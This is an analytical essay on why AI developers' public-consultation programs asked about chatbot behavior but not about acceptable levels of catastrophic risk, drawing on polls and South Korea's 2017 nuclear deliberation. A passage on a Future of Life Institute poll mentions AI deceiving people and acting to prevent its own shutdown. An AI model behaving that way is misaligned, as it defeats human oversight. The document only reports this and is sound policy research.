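When OpenAI launched its grants in May 2023, it wrote that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". In the same announcement, it suggested asking the public how varied the people shown should be when a user asks for a picture of "a nurse". OpenAI said it limited the grants to model behavior because this "enables A/B tests with modified model behavior", meaning comparisons between a changed model and an unchanged one.

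Some organizers said that certain questions need expert knowledge, and OpenAI said that it saw public input as a complement to regulation. Anthropic's and Meta's reasons mostly have to be inferred from how they designed their programs. Other explanations are inferred from events. Developers can train a principle into a model but not a threshold for acceptable risk, the first programs began before the safety frameworks came out, and the companies may have wanted to keep control over releases. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and the best one for a 2023 pilot may not be the best one for a 2025 survey.

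### A/B tests

Suppose a grant team's participants had recommended that a chatbot explain what a medicine does but never suggest a dose. OpenAI could have tested this rule, probably in a matter of weeks, by training one model to follow it, leaving another unchanged, and giving each to a different group of people. It could then have measured which answers people found more useful and how often each model made a dangerous mistake.

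A risk threshold doesn't allow anything similar. A company that accepts a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year has about a 99% chance of getting through ten years without one. If it accepts one in 100,000, it has a 99.99% chance. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence of which limit the company had kept to. And even someone who knew the exact risk couldn't tell from it which limit people ought to accept.

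OpenAI also left out other subjects that it couldn't test this way, as we would expect if testing was the real reason. It acknowledged that a democratic process could also address the use of AI in various contexts, its economic impact and the distribution of its benefits, but it set these aside. This is fairly good evidence that nobody at OpenAI singled out risk for exclusion. OpenAI also told applicants that it would consider how "actionable" their results were, which fits a preference for recommendations it could try out on a model.

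However, OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that the answers mattered less than better methods for getting them, and a team can test a method on any question. OpenAI suggested measuring things such as participant satisfaction, changes in polarization and the ability to handle large numbers of people. A team could have measured all of these in a discussion of acceptable risk. It could also have asked two separate groups the same question to see whether their answers were similar.

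The A/B tests also don't seem to have mattered much. When OpenAI listed its main lessons from the grants in January 2024, it discussed unstable opinions, recruitment and polarization, but no test of a changed model. Anthropic came closer to the original idea by training two models that differed only in their constitutions. Meta compared people's opinions before and after a discussion, which it could have done on almost any subject. So testing explains the scope of OpenAI's fourteen-week pilot and Anthropic's experiment quite well, but not the scope of Meta's forums.

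### Training a principle and binding an executive

Anthropic used the public's principles to score replies during training, which changed the model without anyone having to obey the principles afterward. A risk threshold works only if executives later agree not to release a finished and expensive model. An organizer who wants results might reasonably prefer answers that engineers can implement.

This explanation fits how OpenAI set up its Collective Alignment team. In January 2024 the team consisted of Tyna Eloundou and Teddy Lee, who hoped to hire a research engineer and a research scientist, according to VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR*. It was going to work closely with the Human Data team, which Lee had helped to found and which builds systems for collecting human feedback on OpenAI's models. OpenAI therefore had its public input team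 work with the people who supply training data, while a different part of the company, with its own advisory group, was responsible for the capability thresholds.

Companies may also find general discussions of AI hard to use. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews about public participation with nine people who worked at AI companies and three outside specialists. One practitioner said that working on a product gives a conversation goals, so participants' feedback is "much clearer". Another recalled asking members of the public to discuss the benefits, harms and uses of AI models in general. The discussion lacked focus, and the company didn't find it useful. A manager with that experience might well avoid a forum on catastrophic risk. But a question about risk can be as specific as one about a product if the organizers describe one model, one kind of attack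 and the available safeguards.

The bigger problem is that none of the programs on model behavior were binding, so executives could have received public advice about a risk threshold on the same terms. A public recommendation could even have gone through the procedures that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic use to propose changes to the safety frameworks. The lack of a way to enforce an answer therefore can't explain why nobody asked the public about acceptable risk, unless the companies also expected that even advice would be hard to ignore.

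### Technical knowledge and value judgments

The organizers of the 2023 risk survey said they limited their questions partly because designing evaluations takes expertise. In the OpenAI Forum talk that July, Divya Siddarth of CIP said that you can't go to people and ask them "what kinds of evaluations would you design". Specialists also find this hard. If somebody says that a model should be fair, a researcher still has to decide which prompts to use and what counts as an unfair reply. So CIP asked people about their worries and planned to match these to possible tests.

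Saffron Huang ran CIP with Siddarth and led the paper on Anthropic's experiment. She wanted a committee of experts to check that the list of risks was complete and that researchers could build the tests within a few years. She thought the public's worries should count, but that nobody could say exactly how much they should count.

This reasoning applies to much of a capability threshold. Few people could judge whether a model's score on questions about laboratory work means the model would help an amateur grow a pathogen. One practitioner whom Groves and colleagues interviewed worried about this and asked what it means to consult people who are affected by the latest systems but don't understand them.

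Evaluators' technical training doesn't prepare them to choose an acceptable level of risk. Suppose they estimate that releasing a model would add between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a million people. Their training qualifies them to produce that range and explain why it is so wide, but not to decide whether faster drug research is worth the danger, or whether a cautious company should act on the middle of the range or the worst end. Koessler and her co-authors called choices like these mostly value judgments.

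People who worked on the programs make the same distinction. In his 2024 talk for OpenAI, Lee described a plan for conversations about mental health that separated "norm setting" from drafting rules, so that experts who worry about a shortage of therapists, for example, would not write their own values into the model.

Kris Rose, who has since left Meta for IBM, makes the point more generally in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026), which proposes that the public define "the values and the priorities" while experts provide the technical implementation. Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, an organization that promotes citizens' assemblies, criticizes the companies' programs but agrees with this division. In a speech summarized in DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, she said that experts can tell us what is possible, but that we need public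 deliberation to determine what is desirable. On that principle, the public should decide how much risk is acceptable, so it is odd that Lee's and Rose's own programs didn't ask about it.

Secrecy is a better reason than expertise for not asking the public about acceptable risk. Rose would leave some issues "beyond public view" to experts, and his example is national security. Evidence that a model can help build a weapon may be useful to somebody who wants to build one, so a company can't put it in an information pack for a thousand people. Participants would have to trust someone else's summary, but they could still judge whether a risk with a stated likelihood and death toll is acceptable without seeing how to build the weapon.

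The people who chose the questions may also not have seen the limit on risk as a value judgment. In the Forum talk, Huang said that language models are more "explicitly values laden" than earlier technologies because they talk, and will give an opinion on abortion to anyone who asks. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI compared them with social media, where choosing what to show people also involved values, but the choice was hidden in an algorithm. She wondered what would have happened if someone had asked the public about news feeds in the early years. A capability threshold is more like the news feed than the chatbot, because it looks like an engineering decision but contains a judgment about how much harm to tolerate.

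If that is right, nobody had to decide to keep the question from the public. This seems plausible for some of the engineers and product staff. It is less plausible in the case of OpenAI's announcement, which mentioned deployment decisions, or of CIP, which lists "appropriate risk" among the choices that a few people make for everyone else.

### What changed after the frameworks came out

In the spring and summer of 2023, there were almost no risk thresholds to ask the public about. OpenAI, CIP and Anthropic all began their programs before September, when Anthropic published the first of the companies' frameworks. Before then, participants and most people at OpenAI would not have understood a question about whether to release a model at the "High" level in biology.

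Timing doesn't explain why nobody asked the more basic question of how likely a catastrophe would have to be before a company should withhold a model, because that question doesn't depend on any framework. If timing had been the main obstacle, the subject should also have changed once the frameworks existed. In January 2024, about a month after adopting its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI assigned its new team to collect "public input on model behavior". Meta held its second forum on generative AI five months after it signed the Seoul commitments and about four months before it published its own framework. Its staff were presumably working on limits for catastrophic risk around the time participants were discussing what an AI agent should remember. In its 2025 exercise and the January 2026 follow-up, OpenAI again asked people to compare replies.

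Inertia may be part of the reason. By 2024 the companies had software, outside partners and employees for asking about behavior, and repeating an exercise is easier than proposing a new one that involves the safety team, the lawyers and the chief executive. The companies may also have copied one another. An interviewee told Groves and colleagues that "all the AI companies just look at each other", and the researchers relate this to a theory that firms under the same economic conditions grow alike. CIP worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Aviv Ovadya, who advised OpenAI's grant program, said at Lee's talk that he was trying to encourage a sort of "race to the top" among the companies. The three programs therefore shouldn't be treated as independent decisions. If Anthropic and Meta were partly following OpenAI, a practical choice that a few people made in May 2023 could have shaped all three.

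The pace of AI development also makes it hard to consult the public. Huang said in 2023 that the technology was accelerating "much faster than our democratic structures can handle". Anthropic has since issued five versions of its safety framework in a single year, so an assembly that took six months might give advice on a capability threshold that no longer existed. This is a real objection to asking the public about the details of capability thresholds, but it applies much less to a risk threshold, because the number of deaths people are willing to risk shouldn't depend on a company's latest policy.

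### Leaving risk to governments

OpenAI described the grants as "complements rather than substitutes" for government regulation, and wanted the public to choose rules for AI "within the bounds defined by the law". On this view, legislators set the outer limits, and the public helps a company make the many smaller decisions that the law leaves open. A limit on catastrophic risk would be the legislators' responsibility.

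OpenAI's later statements are consistent with this. *Built for broad benefit* supports an international organization that could coordinate the leading AI developers and make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary. One reason it gives is that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape". *Our principles* expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. Neither passage mentions asking the public directly.

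There are good arguments for this arrangement. An engineered pandemic could kill people anywhere, and 1,000 participants chosen by a company have no authority to accept that risk for them. A parliament has a stronger claim to that authority, at least for its own country. A law for the whole industry would also protect people better than a limit that only one company observes. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich goes further and rejects democratizing AI through more participation. In passages quoted in *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, a post from the Odyssean Institute, he calls the idea "resource intensive" and "morally myopic", and would rather make existing administrative and executive bodies more democratic.

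But the questions OpenAI suggested don't match this division of labor between governments and the public. One was about when an assistant may give medical, financial or legal advice, and governments regulate all three, often strictly. OpenAI apparently thought the public could usefully discuss a regulated subject as long as the results stayed within the law, and it could have treated catastrophic risk the same way.

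Governments also hadn't done their part. The nations that agreed at Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds still had no common definition of an intolerable AI risk by early 2025, and companies meanwhile used their own limits. A company that believed governments should set the limit, but had to set a temporary one until they did, could have complemented regulation by consulting the public on that limit and passing the results to regulators.

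At least one adviser to OpenAI's grant program would probably have welcomed a broader question. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, wrote *We need to democratize AI* with John Tasioulas in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman. They argue that companies caught up in internal politics are poorly suited to deal with the risks of AI and that governments are too slow. They want citizens' assemblies to hold the companies to account. This doesn't establish whether Landemore or anyone else proposed a broader question to OpenAI.

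### Keeping control of releases

A binding limit on risk could delay a product worth billions of dollars, so a company has a motive to set the limit itself. The political scientist Henry Farrell made this argument in November 2023 in Programmable Mutter's *There's a model for democratizing AI*, where he wrote that OpenAI was asking for democracy "only without the politics". He thought the company wanted to hand over only awkward questions that it preferred not to answer itself and that "didn't interfere directly with its profit model". In his view, it could ignore inconvenient advice and let the public take the blame for controversial decisions.

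Farrell objects to more than the choice of questions. He argues that democracy depends on organized groups, such as unions and parties, as well as on the discussion among individuals in OpenAI's definition. These groups work out their members' interests and have enough power to defend them. His example is the 2023 Hollywood actors' strike. The studios had wanted the right to use AI reproductions of actors indefinitely, even after their deaths. After months without work, the actors' union won a deal that gave its members a share in the profits from the technology. The union didn't have to wait for the studios to put the subject on an agenda. Participants in a company forum disperse after a weekend and can't withhold anything the company needs.

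This argument is strong for actors' pay but weaker for catastrophic risk. Actors are an identifiable group, work for the same employers and can strike. A pandemic could harm nearly everyone, but each person has a small stake and other things to worry about, and groups like that are notoriously hard to organize. Random selection is one of the few ways to give them a voice. But Farrell is right that a voice isn't the same as power, and asking an advisory forum about risk would not have changed who decides.

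Chwalisz is a more moderate critic who regards the experiments as important building blocks. According to DemNext, she said that the companies keep control of the agenda, so "key questions are often off the table", and that the public's advice doesn't bind them. She also criticized the methods, including online-only formats, narrow samples and, in Anthropic's experiment, the exclusion of people who know little about AI. She asked whether a process commissioned by the organization it is supposed to govern can ever be real democratic oversight, or whether it is a sophisticated way of seeking legitimacy.

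The Odyssean Institute's post is harsher. It says the grants looked like "market research masquerading as a public good" and had no connection to OpenAI's decisions about releases. The second point seems correct, going by what OpenAI has published. The post is less convincing on Anthropic's experiment, where it cites the statement "AI should be controlled and have limits" as a sign that participants didn't understand the task. They may have understood it and wanted to talk about something else. The institute also promotes its own method of public deliberation, which it had not yet carried out in full.

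The best evidence from inside companies comes from Groves and colleagues, whose research institute takes no money from technology firms. They found that participation at commercial AI labs gave the public no power over decisions, and that staff often had to justify it in terms of revenue. One practitioner described an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Two said that companies often invite subject specialists instead of ordinary people. However, the researchers sent 47 personal invitations and got 12 interviews, mostly with people who already cared about the subject. The researchers finished in January 2023, before any of the OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta programs described here, and didn't name the interviewees' employers. The interviews make it more believable that a company would avoid a question that could hurt its business, but they don't show that these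 three companies did.

Farrell's claim about the profit model is too strong. Profit alone doesn't explain the agenda, because the programs raised some questions with money at stake. OpenAI suggested asking how far an assistant should adapt to its user and whether it should offer emotional support. Meta asked whether chatbots may use people's past conversations or act as romantic partners. Strict answers to any of these could have made the products less attractive. In 2025, OpenAI also turned down or postponed participants' requests for tailored political content and erotica, which some users would presumably have paid for.

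A narrower explanation fits better, which is that the companies were willing to discuss how a product works but kept the decision about whether to release it to themselves. None of the programs let participants stop or delay a model by vote. Anthropic later postponed a training run, which shows that a developer will sometimes accept a delay, but its own leadership made that decision.

The narrower version has a weakness too. Because every program was advisory, a question about acceptable risk would not have taken the decision away from anybody. Anthropic even asked Americans about slowing AI development in its 2025 survey, and published their low trust in AI companies. The explanation therefore works only if an advisory answer about risk would have hurt companies in a way that those answers didn't. This is plausible. If 80% of a representative sample had said that one chance in 10,000 of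 a catastrophe was too high, journalists, legislators and plaintiffs' lawyers could have quoted the figure at every later release. General support for a slowdown puts much less pressure on a company, because it doesn't imply that a particular model has failed.

Governments, like companies, often want to choose the questions. Canning Malkin, a researcher who has studied citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that governments rarely approach such processes as neutral parties and set a "ceiling" on the discussion before they have selected the experts or the participants. Unlike a company's leaders, though, a government answers to voters and may lose an election if it does this.

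Outsiders' influence over a company depends heavily on whether their decisions are binding, as Meta's Oversight Board shows. Meta has pledged to follow the board's rulings on individual posts, but on other matters the board only advises. In 2023 it recommended that Meta suspend the account of Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, who had posted videos threatening his opponents with violence. Meta didn't do so. Removing a post also costs Meta very little compared with canceling a model, so its pledge on posts is only weak evidence that it would accept a binding decision to cancel a model.

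### What people inside the programs have said

The staff who ran these programs don't sound as if they were trying to keep power from the public. Lee said in his talk that he didn't think you can trust "any single small group of people" to make the best choices for humanity. Eloundou told VentureBeat that many would call the team's goal of democratic processes for AI a "moonshot". Lee compared the work to democracy, which people have to keep working at and never finish. Rose, while still at Meta, told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment was "very real" and that the Oversight Board had been a way of "divesting power away from the company".

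These replies answer the charge of insincerity fairly well, but not the charge about the agenda, since employees can believe in public input and still have authority over only a small part of what their company does. Rose comes close to conceding this in his 2026 article, where he writes that many of the early initiatives "were seen as 'nice to have'" and were easy to keep apart from core governance. He was describing the whole field, not Meta in particular, but he had run one of its largest programs. He now thinks this has changed because public anxiety about AI has become a commercial risk, and he suggests a "People's Constitutional AI Council" that could move from public input to public oversight.

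Altman seems to have seen public input as a way to learn people's preferences rather than as oversight. In November 2023, while discussing how OpenAI should choose the rules for its models' behavior, he told the journalist Billy Perrigo and a colleague that AI had made "mass-scale direct democracy" possible, since it can chat with everybody and find out what they actually prefer. A company that learns people's preferences can serve them better, but it still decides which preferences to ask about. Perrigo reports Altman's remark in *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'*, his introduction to a longer story for TIME. He also describes a meeting in early May 2023 at which Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, asked Colin Megill, one of the creators of Polis, for help. OpenAI announced the grants later that month. If the planning was as quick as this suggests, a convenient subject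 that the company could test would have been a natural choice.

An article on OpenAI's forum site that September may contain the nearest thing to an argument against letting the public stop a model. Andresen warned that maximizing profit is a poor substitute for human values and could have disastrous results, but added that it didn't seem "feasible or advisable" to hold up the technology indefinitely because people can't agree. That is an argument against waiting for a consensus on AI as a whole, not against asking people which risks would justify holding back one model.

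None of these people said whether anyone at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta had proposed a question about acceptable risk or, if so, why the company had rejected it. Meeting minutes, an early draft of OpenAI's eight questions, or the messages in which Meta and Stanford agreed on topics might settle the matter, but the public evidence considered here includes no such internal records. The A/B tests are therefore OpenAI's stated reason, and the wish to keep control of releases is a motive that critics attribute to it. The stated reason explains the first round of grants well but the later rounds poorly, because by then OpenAI had written down its capability thresholds and had a team whose whole job was public input.

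## Can members of the public judge how much AI risk is acceptable?

A company might leave the public out, even if it has no wish to protect its releases, because it thinks ordinary people can't judge a one in 100,000 chance of an engineered pandemic. Whether it is right depends on which of three tasks it means: estimating how large a risk is, deciding whether the risk is worth bearing, or checking whether the company or regulator kept to a limit once one is set.

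A citizens' assembly would be bad at assessing how dangerous a model is. If a new model starts helping testers with a step in making a pathogen, evaluators may have only days to find out how serious this is, while an assembly needs weeks to learn the basics. The evidence is also highly specialized. After Meta's 2024 forum, Stanford CDDRL reported that participants understood some facts about AI better but still struggled with the more technical ones.

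The second task depends mostly on what people value, and people can do it slowly, before any emergency. They can also decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency, so that officials can act fast without having to invent rules. The third task resembles a jury's work. Suppose a company set a limit in March, its evaluators reported in June that a model exceeded it, and the company released the model in July. A panel could hear the company's reasons and judge whether they were good enough, even if it could not repeat the tests.

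The first two tasks overlap a bit, because nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe without deciding what counts as one. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing much changed. Such outcomes included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Treating these as equally bad would value a life at $100,000, which many people would dispute. So a panel should probably define the harm before the experts estimate its likelihood.

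### Surveys on how much risk people would tolerate

An Australian survey of 933 people, described in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026), comes closest to asking for a risk threshold. Among respondents, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. To cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, 80% supported delaying advanced AI by ten years, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

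Unlike the developers' programs, this survey asked people to weigh a probability against something they would gain or give up. But a regulator would set very different limits depending on which answers they relied on. The risk of death in commercial aviation is about one in 30 million per flight. If everyone who didn't reject the 1% risk would really accept it, at least 44% of the sample both demanded aviation-level safety and accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe in exchange for a stable climate and 20 more years of life. These answers aren't necessarily contradictory, since people may reasonably run a larger risk for such enormous benefits.

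Some of the inconsistency may arise because very small probabilities are hard to grasp. One in 30 million and one in 100,000 both sound tiny. The majority for a 50-year delay is also a little suspicious, because many respondents wouldn't live to see the end of it, and some were probably endorsing safety in general without weighing the downsides of waiting.

Organizers can help by converting a limit into terms that people use in their own lives. If 20 developers each run a risk of one in 100,000 per year, which sounds negligible, the total is about one in 5,000 per year, or 1.6% over an 80-year life. Organizers can also check whether the numbers affected people's answers by asking a random half of the group about a risk ten times as large as the one given to the other half. If both halves give the same answers, nobody should base a threshold on those answers.

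Noetel writes that even on the lower expert estimates, AI is 4,000 times riskier than flying, as if five Dreamliners crashed every day. At about 300 people per aircraft, that would be roughly 550,000 deaths a year, compared with about 150 in commercial aviation. But the forecasters he cites gave a 2% to 12% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, and the comparison apparently spreads the expected deaths evenly over the years. It therefore overstates the danger for people who doubt the forecasts and understates it for people who especially dread a single large disaster.

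### Polls on pausing development and releasing models

Most other polls have asked about policies, without stating a level of risk. On 10 and 11 June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely US voters from online panels that people choose to join. It made them choose between pairs of policies, including these:

| First policy | Second policy | Chose first | Chose second | Not sure |
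|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards | Ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Ban on systems more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Required government review of the most capable models | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 13% |

The standards would have to prevent people from using AI to make biological weapons and prevent AI from evading human control. The ban would last until research proved the more powerful systems safe.

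Support for the ban was either 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative. The three results are consistent with each other, since voters as a group preferred standards to a ban and a ban to nothing. I think this makes them better evidence against the claim that pollsters can get whatever answer they like than for it, though a critic could cite the gap as proof. Publishing one of the pairs without the others would be misleading.

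Wording did affect the level of support, though not its direction. Across eight questions about federal oversight, support ranged from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory standards over no regulation, and a risk threshold depends on the level. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it. Respondents didn't have to say what would count as a demonstration, so a company offering a 99% chance of keeping control and one offering 99.999% could both claim public support.

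The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gave respondents more information, covering potential benefits as well as risks. The institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion. The poll surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and defined superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Of those surveyed, 64% said such AI should either never be developed or be developed only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe, including 30% who said never. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many people must have supported both.

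The poll gives mixed evidence on whether people who know more about AI are more cautious about it. It included a quiz on what AI can already do, and 79% of high scorers considered human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But respondents earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so high scores partly reflected having already heard about the dangers. Also, 52% of respondents who worked in AI supported unrestricted development.

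By the autumn of 2026, several polls had found majorities for slowing down:

- According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults found that 55% thought it would be a good thing to slow AI development and 13% a bad thing.
- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 adults in which people wanted slower development, but very few wanted to stop AI completely.
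- In an AP-NORC poll, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".
- Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% favored a pause in both AI development and data center construction. She also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

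Many respondents may have been thinking of something other than catastrophic risk, so these results may not show how much of it the public would accept. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other respects. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children were the themes most likely to mobilize them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A majority for a pause could therefore consist largely of people worried about work.

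Two Australian results show how much survey answers can depend on the format of the question. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that 64% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, up from 52% in 2024. The question began "Weighing up the potential benefits and risks of AI, on balance, do you think" and offered two answers, one for each side. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (February 2026) put the figure at 46%. If the campaign's question also let people say that risks and benefits were about equal, that alone could explain most of the gap.

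The polls from 2025 and 2026 are strong evidence that few Americans want AI left unregulated. But the polls can't show what people would accept once they had learned the downsides of a limit, or whether they would stand by their answer afterward.

### How South Koreans decided on two nuclear reactors

In 2017, South Korea asked a randomly selected group of citizens to consider whether the country should resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. President Moon Jae-in, who had promised to make the country nuclear-free, had halted construction when the reactors were 28.8% complete and had cost $1.4 billion. After protests, he agreed to let citizens consider the question. The following account comes mainly from Participedia, an online catalog of public participation projects.

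The cabinet set up a task force with a nine-member committee, chosen from candidates nominated by academic institutions. The committee chose Deliberative Polling, the method Meta later used. It first surveyed about 20,000 people, sampled by region, gender and age, of whom 5,981 were willing to take part. The committee grouped these volunteers by gender, age and whether they supported the reactors, opposed them or were undecided, and drew 500 at random. Of the 500, 471 (94%) voted, a much higher share than at Meta's October 2023 forum.

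The learning phase lasted 33 days. Participants received a 70-page book in which the committee explained the process and the science, and each side made its own case. The committee reversed the order of the two sides' chapters in half of the copies. Participants could also watch 11 online lectures, one on the process and five from each side. Each side's lectures covered safety, electricity supply, the effect on industry, energy policy and its final arguments. Overall, 92% of participants took part in the lectures. Experts from both sides answered questions throughout the learning phase.

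From 13 to 15 October, the participants met in person for sessions on the general arguments, safety and the environment, the economy, and the final decision. In each session, both sides gave presentations, groups of nine or ten talked for an hour, and every group asked each side one question. The side asked had two minutes to answer, the other side had two minutes to reply, and the first side then had one minute to respond.

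Participants favored completing the reactors over abandoning them by 59.5% to 40.5%. The committee's chair, Kim Ji-hyung, said that participants had become "increasingly convinced" that construction should resume, and that many people in their 20s and 30s had changed their views (Jung, 2017, *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*). The committee gave a margin of error of 3.6 points and said a stable power supply was one of the main reasons for the result (VnExpress, *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*).

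In the long run, 53.2% of participants also wanted to reduce nuclear power, while 35.5% wanted to keep relying on it. At least one in eight must therefore have voted to finish these two reactors while wanting less nuclear power later. Participants had rated safety as their most important consideration, at 6.7 out of 7, ahead of a stable supply at 6.33 and the environment at 6.29. As a group, they still accepted the risk of these two reactors but wanted the country to bear less of this risk over time. That position seems sensible, and a yes-or-no poll would have missed it.

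The vote was advisory, but Moon accepted it. World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision* reports that he promised to "quickly resume" construction and asked supporters of his campaign pledge to respect the outcome. He also said the government wouldn't allow new reactors, which matched the participants' wish to reduce nuclear power.

### Did the briefings steer the vote?

Whoever writes a briefing can influence people without saying anything false, by choosing what to include and who speaks last. The Korean committee had outside experts check every number in the two sides' chapters, but nobody reviewed the arguments. Some critics said the government had pressured participants to vote against the reactors by stopping construction before the process began. If so, the pressure didn't work, since participants rejected Moon's position by 19 points even though his government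 had paid for the process.

*Deliberative Effect and Opinion Changes*, a Korean statistical study, tested the point more directly. It found that the process as a whole didn't push people in either direction, and that the small-group discussions had the largest influence on whether they changed their minds. The televised debates shifted opinion toward abandoning the reactors, while the expert debates shifted it toward finishing them. These effects seem to have roughly offset each other, but an organizer who had used only one of the two formats might have got a different margin. This is a good reason to use several formats and to let each side prepare its own material.

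*How deliberation changes public opinions on nuclear energy* (2020) found that learning during deliberation deepened the political divide on the issue. A similar group asked about AI might split 60–40, so the organizers should decide beforehand whether that majority is enough. Participants also complained that an hour was too short for nine or ten people, especially since the groups spent much of it agreeing on their question.

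The case shows that randomly chosen people can learn about a dangerous technology, weigh its risks against what they would lose without it, and reach a decision that a government can use. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why deliberative polling?* had argued that the decision was about values as well as technology, and asked of the technocrats, "whose values would they use?" But the participants chose between two options and didn't have to name a probability, and South Korea had used the technology for decades. Choosing a yearly limit on the probability of a new kind of catastrophe would be harder.

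### What a panel on AI limits would have to deal with

No randomly selected assembly or jury seems to have been asked to set a limit on the risk from advanced AI. The closest attempt was a consultation that researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford ran between August and October 2024, described in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). The researchers asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements about thresholds, and separately invited comments from the general public. The consultation did address risk limits, but an open invitation attracts people who already care about the issue.

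People who choose to attend an event about AI risk can have unusual views. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a public event at Harvard arrived with an average estimate of 50.5% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The question, answer format and date differed, but self-selection probably explains much of the gap. OpenAI's grant teams had the opposite problem, because the people they recruited online were too optimistic. Both cases support selecting participants at random and leaving risk estimates to specialists.

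Specialists disagree widely about the size of the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. People can still set a limit without knowing whether a model exceeds it, just as they can agree on a speed limit before anyone has measured a car's speed. But a limit alone isn't enough to decide whether a model may be released. Suppose a panel sets a limit of one in 10,000 per year, and five competent teams estimate a model's risk at one in a million, one in 100,000, one in 20,000, one in 1,000 and one in 100. The middle estimate is below the limit and the two highest are above it, so whether the company may release the model depends on whose estimate counts.

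So the panel would also have to decide how cautious to be when experts disagree. It could use the middle estimate or the worst credible one, and it could also require the developer to prove that the risk is below the limit. Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, and would accept thresholds that are "good, not perfect" as long as they err on the side of safety. A panel could use a handful of worked examples like the one above to discuss how large that margin should be.

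Evidence that is too dangerous to publish is a bigger obstacle for AI than it was for the reactors. In South Korea, opponents of nuclear power could write half of the case and publicly challenge their rivals' figures. Critics of an AI company can't do the same for a test of whether its model helps people make a pathogen, because the company controls the model and has good reasons to keep the details secret. A partial solution is to let outside specialists, including some the critics choose, examine the evidence in private and tell the panel where they disagree with the company's summary.

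Secrecy should cause less trouble when a panel checks whether a company stayed within its risk limit. The panel would need to know what the limit was, what the evaluators concluded, who approved the release and what reasons they gave. A company could disclose nearly all of this without revealing how to make a weapon.

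## How could public input be extended to capability and risk thresholds?

A citizens' panel could decide to accept a yearly risk of at most one in 10,000, but evaluators can't test a model for that probability directly. Someone first has to work out which model capabilities would raise the risk to that level. A public process on risk therefore needs more stages than the programs on model behavior had. The organizers choose which decision to ask about, write a question, brief the participants and obtain a limit. Experts translate the limit into a capability threshold, the developer publishes its response, and an outside body later checks whether the developer did what it said it would. Nobody seems to have tried the whole sequence for AI, but most of the stages have precedents, and in late 2026 developers began to set up part of the outside checking.

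### Choosing the decision and writing the question

The organizers should probably start from a decision that a developer will soon have to make, such as whether to release its next model to anyone with an account. They also have to specify the harm, because a limit on deaths from engineered pathogens is little use for judging blackouts caused by hackers. Koessler and colleagues put this step before any discussion of how much risk is acceptable. The organizers must also say whether the limit covers one model or the whole industry, since small risks from many companies add up.

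If the organizers don't set the subject, catastrophic risk may never come up. A forum post, *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, predicts that AI safety won't be a concern in most assemblies outside a few countries. So the organizers need to make catastrophic risk the subject, while leaving participants free to answer that no added risk is acceptable. CIP's moderators removed such an answer in 2023.

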